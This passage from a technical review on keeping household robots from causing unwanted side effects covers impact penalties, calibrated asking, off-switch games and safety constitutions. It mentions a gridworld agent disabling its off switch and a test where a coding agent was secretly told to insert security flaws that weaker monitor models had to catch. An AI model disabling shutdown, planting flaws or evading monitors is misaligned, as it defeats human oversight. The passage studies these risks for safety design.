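where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the robot needs when it follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a number at or just below 1. When it is below 1, states that take longer to reach score lower. A penalty could simply measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline, but this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change. The robot would pay as much for throwing away an old newspaper as for throwing away the newspaper and the jigsaw. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every possible state $s$:

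$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

In one gridworld, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could not restore the original state whichever direction it pushed. Agents using relative reachability took a slightly longer route that left the box movable, while agents using the simpler measure pushed it into a corner, where it could no longer be moved.

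The exact calculation is infeasible in a real home. Fifty objects that could each be in any of 20 places have about $10^{65}$ arrangements, and the formula compares them in pairs. It also gives every arrangement equal weight, including those that don't matter to the people who live there. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states and learning from people which ones matter.

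Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a short list of auxiliary tasks. For each task $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best result the robot could still achieve on it after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues reduce the task reward as follows:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

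The fraction is the total change in what the robot could achieve, relative to what it could achieve by doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight. The auxiliary tasks don't have to include what the designers really want. In a gridworld test, five randomly generated tasks were enough to prevent the side effect.

Unlike relative reachability, this formula also penalises gains in ability. Turner (2022) explains in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from avoiding being switched off, because the robot would be keeping abilities it would otherwise have lost. The full method gave the best outcome in all five of Turner's gridworlds. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off switch, and one that used the never-acted baseline put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But a penalty on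 gains is awkward in a home, because moving the walking frame closer to the older resident's chair would count against the robot.

The future-tasks variant rewards the robot for keeping later tasks possible. The robot imagines receiving a new task at random once the current one ends, and earns more if it could finish that task quickly. On its own, this brings back the sushi problem, because the robot can't serve a cake that the grandchild has eaten and so gains by taking it from her. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the robot with an imaginary copy that did nothing. When outcomes are predictable, task $i$ is worth

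$$V_i(s, s') = \gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}$$

where $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$ are the steps that the robot and its copy would need, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and fetching the tablets takes two steps from the table or five from the cupboard. Putting them in the cupboard lowers the value of that task from 0.81 to 0.59. Moving them one step away leaves it at 0.81, because the copy still needs two. The grandchild keeps her cake because the copy couldn't serve it either.

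In gridworlds small enough for exact calculation, this method avoided both side effects and interference. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the hardest test, a room with only three boxes and three coins. With a neural network estimating the values instead, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in that room, compared with three without the penalty.

### The organiser at two weights

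Attainable utility is the easiest of these measures to apply to the older resident's kitchen. A designer could score three auxiliary tasks from 0 to 1 by how easily the residents can do them: taking the pills, walking to the bathroom and continuing the jigsaw. To clear the kitchen table, the robot can put the pill organiser in the high cupboard or on the jigsaw table, where the older resident can see and reach it but the partner has less room for loose pieces.

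| Where the organiser goes | Task reward | Take pills | Walk to bathroom | Continue jigsaw | Relative change | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the kitchen table | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High cupboard | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Jigsaw table | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The relative change for the cupboard is the 0.5 lost on the pills, divided by the 2.5 that the three tasks score if the robot does nothing. The robot hides the organiser at the lower weight and uses the jigsaw table at the higher one. The walk to the bathroom doesn't affect the choice, but it would if the robot cleared the table by putting a chair in the hallway.

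Above a weight of 11.25, the robot leaves the organiser where it is, which is what the older resident wants. But the same weight applies to every other chore. If putting the milk back in the fridge earns 0.5 and has a relative change of 0.05, the robot stops doing it at any weight above 10. At weights between 10 and 11.25, it would therefore leave the milk out to spoil but still move the tablets.

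### Whose abilities count

The table measures what the residents can do, but the published formula uses the robot's abilities, and a robot with long arms can easily open a high cupboard. For the robot, the pills task would mean fetching the tablets, and using the cupboard might lower the robot's score on it only from 0.9 to 0.85. The relative change is then 0.02, and the cupboard scores 0.96 at a weight of 2. If the figures for the jigsaw table stay the same, the cupboard scores higher than the jigsaw table at every weight, because it has a higher reward and a lower penalty.

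A robot could keep all its own options open while taking away the older resident's, which seems the most serious obstacle to using these penalties in a home. Anticipatory planning has the same limitation, because Dhakal and colleagues count a side effect only as extra work for the robot.

*Be Considerate* (2021) describes learning agents that take into account the future welfare of others and their continued ability to act, whereas earlier work considered only the agent's own future abilities. To apply this in a home, designers would need a model of what each resident can reach, carry and remember. A rough model may be enough to prevent the worst mistakes. For example, if the model includes how high an older resident can reach with one hand on her walking frame, the robot can score her access to items in a cupboard above that height at close to zero.

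Preserving everyone's abilities would also be wrong. When the robot moves bleach to a high shelf, the purpose is to stop the grandchild from reaching it. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this objection with a chemical plant that minimises the total mass of its waste. The plant may use a reaction that produces a little toxic waste instead of one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing the weight on the penalty doesn't fix that. Someone has to decide which changes are bad, so the penalty still depends on some knowledge of what people value.

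### When people move things too

To compare its action with doing nothing, a robot must predict what the residents would have done. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase on the others. They would therefore compare each occasion with what the person was going to do that time, which can be replayed in a simulation but not in a household.

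Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, following an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein. This avoids blaming the robot for every chance event, but it can hide harm. Suppose the grandchild spills the jigsaw on one visit in ten. A robot that kept her out of the room and spilled it itself on one visit in ten would match the baseline. Comparing probabilities is still likely the only practical choice, since nobody can know what a child would have done on a particular afternoon.

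Residents also respond to what the robot does. In Patel and Chernova's simulation, a language model plays the resident, with instructions to minimise its own effort, and may correct the robot, go along with what it did or skip the planned step. If the robot puts a laptop on the sofa and the resident works there all morning, the robot has partly caused the changes that follow. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent. It lists settings with several agents, or with an incomplete view of the surroundings, as open problems, and a robot in a home faces both.

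Designers could penalize the robot only for changes to objects it has handled itself. Its handling of objects is easy to record, and the residents' own changes would not count against it. This approach would miss indirect effects, such as the partner moving his jigsaw to the floor because the robot keeps putting things on the table.

### A robot that does nothing

Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of weights can be narrow and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the robot does its job, but they may jump from a weight at which it does nothing to one at which it does harm. If the formula includes the robot's own abilities, no weight works for the organiser. The robot leaves it on the table at weights above 50 and uses the cupboard at weights below 50.

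An impact penalty can stop a robot from acting, and better prediction can make this worse. Where small actions have large consequences, a robot that predicts those consequences in detail will rate almost everything it does as high-impact. Lowering the penalty's weight enough to let the robot move also lowers the penalty for real harm. In Turner's gridworlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and all the auxiliary tasks, agents with a penalty weight above 1 never reached the goal.

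An idle robot is usually safer than one that hides medicine, but it can still cause harm if the household relies on it to put the walking frame back each evening. Its owner will also be tempted to reduce the penalty for making changes.

### Setting the weight from feedback

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, adjust the weight while the system is running. Several evaluators, which they call overseers, score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default $a_0$:

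$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda_t \Delta$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. An overseer can be any source of scores, so one could check medicine and another whether the older resident can reach a shelf. This would be a practical way to account for her abilities without calculating the value of every future task.

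The guarantee is that the average loss over the first $t+1$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. It holds for any sequence of situations, even a hostile one. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the default never causes a loss, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the system sees each loss immediately.

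Suppose a home robot takes 20 unrequested actions a day, with a target of 1% bad actions, a step size of 0.3, a starting weight of 0 and $\bar\lambda$ equal to 5. The guarantee would allow up to 23 bad actions in the first 30 days, and about one every five days in the long run. A bad action raises the weight by 0.297 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.003. After 99 harmless actions, or about five days, the weight is back to its earlier value and the robot acts as freely as it did before the mistake. That might be acceptable when the robot misplaces forks, but not when it misplaces blood thinners. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

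The feedback the robot receives is another weak point. Random errors that average out have been shown to add only a shrinking term to the bound, as has a limited delay. But if the older resident can't reach the cupboard or has forgotten the tablets, bad actions go unreported, and the errors all go in one direction. If the robot learns of only 30% of its bad actions, holding the reported rate at 1% allows a true rate of about 3.3%.

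The main tests used software agents. In one, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. For the most thorough patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. Weaker models scored the patches without being told what to look for. With a 5% target, the system selected a flawed patch 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% with no penalty. But it solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29% with no penalty and 12% when it always took the cautious default, so it lost most of the benefit of the better patches.

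The other main test used a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, with a target violation rate of 10%, the agent committed violations 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% with no penalty, and kept most of its reward. There was also a small gridworld experiment. None of these tests included a robot or a physical object, so they are evidence that the controller can keep violations near a target when it detects them, but little evidence about whether it would detect them in a kitchen.

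### Simpler limits

Designers can also restrict unrequested actions with fixed rules. Krakovna and colleagues think such rules work well when designers know exactly what the robot must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general way of preventing side effects. This inflexibility matters less for a robot that tidies one home, because the robot can leave a chore undone if the rules don't fit.

| Limit | What happens to the organiser | Harm it can miss | What the household gives up |
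|---|---|---|---|
| A list of objects the robot may move | It stays, if the robot recognises it | A permitted object in a bad place, such as a laundry basket in the hallway | Help with anything new |
| No discarding | It may go in the cupboard | Anything put out of reach | Clearing out spoiled food and old newspapers |
| Five moves a day | It may go in the cupboard | Harm from any of the five moves | Most of the tidying |

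A list of objects the robot may move protects the organiser best. As with permitted chores, the list has to cover places too, and the robot should leave anything unlisted where it is. But the list depends on the robot recognising objects correctly. A robot that mistook the organiser for a toy box on 1% of days could move it three or four times a year. Requiring high confidence before each move would help, as would a second check for anything that might be medicine.

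A rule against throwing things away targets the losses that people are least able to undo. It should cover pouring away, shredding and flushing as well as using the bin. The robot could put suspected rubbish in an open box for someone to check, but food spoils, so the rule should either exempt it or have the robot prompt a resident. Even if the robot keeps an object, a resident who can't reach it can't reverse the move.

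A daily cap limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices. Cutting unrequested moves from 40 a day to five would reduce the expected harm to an eighth if those five were no riskier than the rest. That may be optimistic, because a robot designed to save time will use its allowed moves on whatever saves the most, such as hiding the organiser, which saves 20 seconds of wiping every day. The cap should count objects, not trips, or clearing the whole table onto a tray could count as one move. Putting something back at a resident's request should not count towards the cap.

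It would make sense for a robot sold today to apply the object list and the rule against discarding first, then a low cap, and to use an impact penalty only to choose among the remaining moves. An error in the penalty's weight would then matter much less. If the error led the robot to choose the wrong shelf, it would misplace only a mug or a tea towel. The robot should still use only shelves that the older resident can reach.

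## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

A list of permitted objects or an impact penalty rules out many bad moves, but the robot still has to decide whether to make each remaining move, ask a resident first, or leave things as they are. It can find the best option with a simple calculation, as long as it has a realistic estimate of how likely it is that somebody wants the move.

### Two thresholds

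Suppose a resident wants a particular unrequested action with probability $p$. The action brings a benefit $b$ if she wants it and costs $c$ if she doesn't, and asking her costs $k$ in time and annoyance. If she always answers correctly, the robot goes ahead after a yes and stops after a no. The expected values are

$$\text{act: } pb - (1-p)c \qquad \text{ask: } pb - k \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0$$

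Asking keeps the whole benefit and removes the risk of a mistake, but it imposes a burden of $k$. It is better than doing nothing when $p > k/b$. Acting is better than asking when the expected harm, $(1-p)c$, is less than $k$, which means $p > 1 - k/c$.

With $b = 1$, $c = 5$ and $k = 0.2$, the robot should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.2, ask when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.96, and act without asking only when $p$ is above 0.96. A robot that can't ask should act whenever $p$ is above $c/(b+c)$, or about 0.83. A robot that can ask should therefore act on its own less often than one that can't.

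Doing nothing scores 0 only if nobody relies on the robot. If the household has come to expect it to put the walking frame back each evening, not doing so might score −3 when the older resident needs the frame. The lower threshold then becomes $0.2/(1+3)$, or 0.05, while the upper one stays at 0.96. Reliance is therefore a reason for the robot to ask more often, but not to act on weaker evidence.

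### What a question costs

The burden a question places on a resident depends on the moment and the person. Patel and Chernova include both the effort of dealing with the robot and the disturbance of having it in the way. They note that earlier work on estimating when people can be interrupted captures only part of this burden. If the older resident is sitting at breakfast, a question takes her a few seconds. If the robot calls from the hallway, she may get up and reach for her walking frame, and she could fall. The robot should go to her and ask while she is seated.

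Some questions are normal when one person helps another. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that requests for clarification make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. But a tenth question in one day is more annoying than the first. Suppose the penalty for each question is 0.2 higher than for the one before.

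| Question of the day | Cost of asking | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 0.83 | Never | 0.83 |

The last column is a problem because a robot that is 90% sure somebody wants an action would ask if this were its first question of the day, but would act without asking if it were the third. A household that is tired of questions would therefore get more unrequested actions, including more mistakes. The calculation is correct if the costs are, but designers could reasonably overrule it by keeping the upper threshold at 0.96 all day. The robot would then leave things alone once the residents were tired of questions.

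The robot can also save its questions and ask them together at a quiet moment, or ask about a rule instead of a single action. If one answer about wiping the table covers the next 30 evenings, the benefit and the harm are both 30 times as large, while the penalty for asking stays at 0.2. Asking is then the best choice if the probability that the resident wants the table wiped is anywhere from 0.7% to 99.87%, assuming that the resident's wishes don't change and that nobody would have corrected the robot along the way. Since wishes do change, such permissions should expire.

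### Harm that cannot be undone

When a mistake would be very harmful, only the upper threshold, above which the robot acts without asking, rises. If mistakenly hiding the pill organiser has a harm score of 1,000, the robot should ask at any probability from 0.2 to 0.9998. It would need about 15,000 similar cases without a mistake to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that it is right 99.98% of the time. No household will provide that many, so the robot should never act on its own estimate here.

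Delaying an irreversible action does more harm in some cases than in others. A robot that leaves an old envelope on the table today can still throw it away tomorrow, after someone has checked the back for a drawing. Most tidying can wait like this, so if the robot asks and gets no answer, it should usually do nothing.

### Getting a probability that can be trusted

All of this depends on $p$. If the robot estimates 0.97 when the true figure is 0.85, it acts and gains 0.10 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.65. Language models are prone to this kind of overconfidence, so a designer cannot yet treat a score of 0.97 from one of them as a probability.

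*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method that works even if the model's scores are unreliable.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the person's instruction, and proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks the best option, as in a multiple-choice test, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
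3. Before the robot goes into use, its designers do the same for 400 cases in which they know the right answer. To allow a 15% error rate, they set a threshold that the right answer reached in at least 341 of the 400.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it asks a person to choose.

This use of past cases to set the threshold is called conformal prediction. If $C(x)$ is the set of options that survive in case $x$, and $y$ is the right answer, the guarantee is

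$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the designers chose. The reasoning is short. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any rank among the 401 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold than this, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 cases they drew. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score that the right answer received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

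When its language model is worse, the robot asks for help more often rather than making more mistakes. Using PaLM 2, a robot in an office kitchen produced a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, its plans were correct only 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two lettered answer options, the robot met the same target but asked for help in 86% of cases. In another test, an arm sorting toy food according to a simulated person's tastes met its 75% target and asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

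These help rates are high for a home. A robot that considered 20 unrequested actions a day and asked about 67% of them would ask about 13 questions. KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the alternatives, but it asks as many questions as it takes to meet a chosen error rate, without accounting for the burden of each question.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and a new home breaks this condition. For example, most people in the 400 calibration cases may have kept their medicine in a cupboard, but the robot's owner may not. Ren and colleagues suggest that the robot could collect cases in its owner's home, with the owner saying what she wanted each time. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. At ten questions a day, a household would need 40 days to label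 that many, and its habits could change in response to the robot during that time.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 5% of them involve medicine, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet an 85% target. Designers could calibrate medicine separately, but the number of cases limits how low an error rate they can set. With 400 cases, the basic method can't support a rate below about 0.25%. If they set a lower one, the method keeps every option and the robot always asks, which is probably right for medicine.

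Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model mentions all the relevant objects, that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, and that the person answers faithfully.

KnowNo starts from an instruction, so somebody always wants something done, and this is the most serious gap for a robot that chooses its own chores. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the robot is deciding what to do with the organiser. Putting it in the cupboard scores 0.45, leaving it on the table scores 0.35, and the remaining options share 0.20. Two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks. If leaving it were not a candidate and its share were divided among the others in proportion to their scores, the cupboard would score 0.69, no other option would reach 0.30, and the robot would put the organiser away without asking.

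"An option not listed here" could in principle cover cases where the robot should do nothing, but only if the language model recognises that doing nothing is the missing option. Including "leave it" in every list would be safer. The calibration cases should also contain many moments when leaving things alone was right, since these probably make up most of a robot's day. The robot's question to the resident should include "leave it" too, because "Cupboard or jigsaw table?" offers only two choices and she may want neither.

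### Methods since KnowNo

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two later conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In each pair, one instruction is clear and the other is ambiguous, such as a request for coffee in "a mug" when there is a ceramic one and a glass one. They sorted the ambiguous instructions by whether the robot should ask. In 42%, the right choice depends on personal preference, so the robot should always ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough, so the robot should rarely ask, just as a person making salad doesn't ask whether to wash the vegetables. The other 15.5% concern safety, where asking an obvious question is more forgivable.

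All the methods performed poorly, and Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the models' scores are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. The language models were already old when tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models), so current ones may do better. The test also gives the robot no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a robot that had been in the home for a month might have learned which mug the partner likes.

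A stricter error rate leaves more options for the robot to choose between, so it asks more questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce these questions in *CoFineLLM* by repeatedly recalculating the threshold while training the language model, and penalising the model when other options remain alongside the right action. Designers then calibrate the finished model in the usual way, so the guarantee still holds. *CoFineLLM* reports fewer requests for help than other training methods, both in a simulated grid world and in tests on a real robot. This helps when the right answer is clear and the model was needlessly unsure. In a home unlike the calibration cases, however, a model trained to favour one option might be more likely to act when it should ask.

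In both of these studies, as in KnowNo, the system starts with an instruction. Lee and colleagues' desk robot acts without one. They compared it with three systems that had no memory of the person's routine. Those systems did nothing whenever the scene was ambiguous, so they rarely disturbed anyone, but two of them almost never helped. The desk robot can also choose to do nothing, but it has no calibrated threshold and can't ask. A robot that chooses its own chores needs a "do nothing" option, a calibrated threshold and a way to ask, and none of these systems has all three.

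### Why an unsure robot gains by deferring

So far, asking has been a rule that designers impose. A robot can also have a reason to defer if its objective is to give residents what they want and its model treats what they want as uncertain. An assistance game models this as a two-player game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the person knows at the start. The robot does well by learning about $\theta$ from the person's actions, including her corrections.

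*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can act at once, which is worth $U$ to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off. The person knows $U$, but the robot doesn't. If she always chooses what is better for her, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, the value of the better of the other two choices.

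Suppose a move by the household robot is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the older resident stops the bad moves, so the advantage of waiting is 0.5. That advantage would disappear if the robot were certain that she wanted the move, since she could then tell it nothing new. This calculation applies the rule for asking with $k$ set to 0.

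A home robot is unlikely to resist being switched off, but it may well ignore a half-spoken "no, leave that" if its software treats the remark as an obstacle to finishing the chore. In the off-switch game, the robot takes the same remark as a sign that the chore was probably a bad idea.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find, however, that a robot programmed to be less sure than its evidence justifies produces less value. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a robot that tidies a house has thousands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game more formally, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that the person has no reason to lie to a robot that shares her goals. This is less reassuring with several residents, because the partner could gain by telling the robot that the older resident wants her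 organiser in the cupboard.

### When the resident errs or the model is wrong

The case for deferring is weaker if people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, if the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better for her, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random. When the second term is larger, the robot expects to do better by not waiting.

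Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. So the grandchild's "yes" should not decide what the robot does with the tablets, and the older resident's walking frame is no reason to discount her answers. Her forgetfulness is harder to deal with, because a robot that has seen her miss her tablets might rate her judgement as poor and start to overrule her. Designers can prevent this by letting any resident's "no" stop an unrequested action. A mistaken "no" usually just leaves the home as it was.

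A mistaken "yes" can do far more harm. Suppose the older resident gives the wrong answer one time in 20, perhaps because she is listening to the radio. If acting on a mistaken "yes" does 5 units of harm and $p$ is 0.9, asking is worth 0.63 and is still the best choice. If it does 1,000 units of harm, asking is worth −4.3, and the robot should leave the object alone without asking.

The robot's model of what people want can also be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and does what it thinks she would prefer. The second robot does better when she sometimes gives poor orders and its model is right. But if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient one.

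Suppose the robot's model represents places only by their height and assumes that the user prefers either higher or lower ones. The best place for the organiser is then always the top shelf or the floor. When she tells the robot to put it on the table, which is in between, the robot concludes that she made a mistake, because no preference the model allows would make the table the best choice. She wants to see the organiser at breakfast, but the model cannot represent that.

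Milli and colleagues found that extra, irrelevant features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. They also propose that the robot always obey its first ten orders and, each time, calculate what it would have done after learning from that order alone. With the right features and a suitable way of estimating preferences, it should nearly always have chosen to obey. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, this recovered much of the loss. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. For a robot that receives few orders, this would mean giving a lot of weight to refusals and corrections.

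### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled one up to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, each a different house in the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out what to build by watching. Each time either player correctly places or removes a block, they earn 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

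A standard learning method failed to train an assistant to help a person build a house from blocks. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing a move. One part of its neural network predicts the finished house and another predicts the person's next action. The software then uses both predictions to search through possible moves.

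| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 participants, who also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two blocks of something it had built wrong, it removed the rest.

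The results depended on how the software modelled people during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. Those that assumed people build almost perfectly were poor at predicting real players and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined imitation of real players with some planning. A household robot would need a similar model of someone who walks with a frame and sometimes forgets things, but there is little data for building one.

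The study is good evidence that a machine can help without being told the goal, even when there are an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about safety at home. A wrong block does about as much harm as a right one does good, so guessing helps on average whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure, and anyone can remove the block a moment later. The assistant also can't ask questions, and it serves one person at a time. Patel and Chernova note that the closest work of this kind is still limited to simulated worlds with known rewards. Nobody can give the robot in the older resident's kitchen the true reward to train on.

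### Permissions for one household

A designer can use these ideas without solving an assistance game. For a robot going on sale soon, sorting unrequested actions into four levels of permission when the household sets it up would be more practical. The losses below are rough judgements for the example household, with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.2 for asking a question.

| Permission | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed to act unasked | Examples |
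|---|---|---|---|
| Act freely | 0.2 | 17% | Wipe the clear parts of the kitchen table; vacuum open floor while nobody is walking |
| Act and report | 2 | 90% | Put the milk back in the fridge and say how long it was out; return towels to their usual low shelf |
| Ask first | 50 | 99.6% | Move the jigsaw or the armchair; bring the walking frame closer; throw away leftovers; wash the glass beside the sink |
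| Never | 1,000 | 99.98% | Move the pill organiser or anything that might be medicine, or put something in front of it; take the frame out of reach; throw away the grandchild's drawings |

However sure it is, the robot should ask in the cases in the third row and hold back in those in the fourth, which protects the household if the robot's confidence is wrong. The probabilities in these two rows explain the reasons for the rules. They are not targets for the robot to reach, because no home would provide enough cases to check them.

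Reporting an action reduces the harm if it was a mistake. If the robot says it has moved the towels, someone can put them back before the older resident goes looking for them. When a report lowers a mistake's harm from 5 to 2, the probability needed to act falls from 96% to 90%. The report has to reach the person affected, not just whoever has the app. Questions should likewise go to whoever owns the object or depends on it.

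"Never" applies only to unrequested actions, so the older resident can still tell the robot to bring her the organiser. A forgotten hob needs separate treatment because waiting for an answer is dangerous. If nobody is in the kitchen, the robot should turn the hob off and report that it has done so.

A chore can need different permissions at different times. Vacuuming is harmless while everyone is sitting down, but the robot should stop when the older resident gets up. Residents may also want to relax some rules, for example by letting the robot wash the glass without asking once the partner has another way to check that she has taken her tablets. They should make these changes themselves. If the robot loosened its own permissions after a run of approvals, it would be relying on its own estimates, and the permissions are there because those estimates can be wrong.

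## Checking plans and movements for danger

Permissions determine which chores a robot may do on its own, but it can still do a permitted chore dangerously. Designers therefore put checks between the planner and the motors. Suppose a robot with no special rules about medicine decides to clear the kitchen table after breakfast while an older resident is still sitting there. The table holds a pan of soup, some plates, a bread knife and a pill organiser. The planner proposes six steps.

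1. Carry the soup to the hob and turn the hob on low, to keep it warm for lunch.
2. Put the plates and the knife in the dishwasher.
3. Put the organiser in the cupboard and shut the door.
4. Wait for the older resident to leave the kitchen.
5. Wipe the table.
6. Turn the hob off.

A language model can judge what a plan means, a formal checker can test the order of its steps, and a safety filter can limit the movements that carry it out.

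### Judging what the plan means

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what objects are and who is present, such as putting bleach beside food. Nobody can list every such combination, so designers use models that have learned about the world from text and pictures. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give such a model a robot constitution, a set of safety rules in ordinary language. The software puts these rules at the start of the model's instructions and prompts the model to check whether a proposed action violates any of them. In one example, a robot chef is about to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The model flags this as breaking a rule about hazards and suggests turning the stove off first.

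Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are a short constitution that tells a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted more practical rules, so they generated them from everyday scenes.

1. The software takes a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an ordinary task in a home or office.
2. A model that handles images and text proposes a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change.
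3. The first model invents several situations to fit the new picture, with good, neutral and bad actions for each. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. A language model works through the resulting list, and adds a rule to the constitution only if it covers something new and creates no ethical conflict with the others.

A language model can then amend the rules. It invents a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats until it finds no more exceptions. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

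Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. It includes questions about the altered pictures, ethical dilemmas, and situations that a model wrote from 338,265 injury reports by American hospitals in 2023. A tested model's score is how often it agrees with people about whether an action is undesirable.

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, adversarial | Average |
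|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
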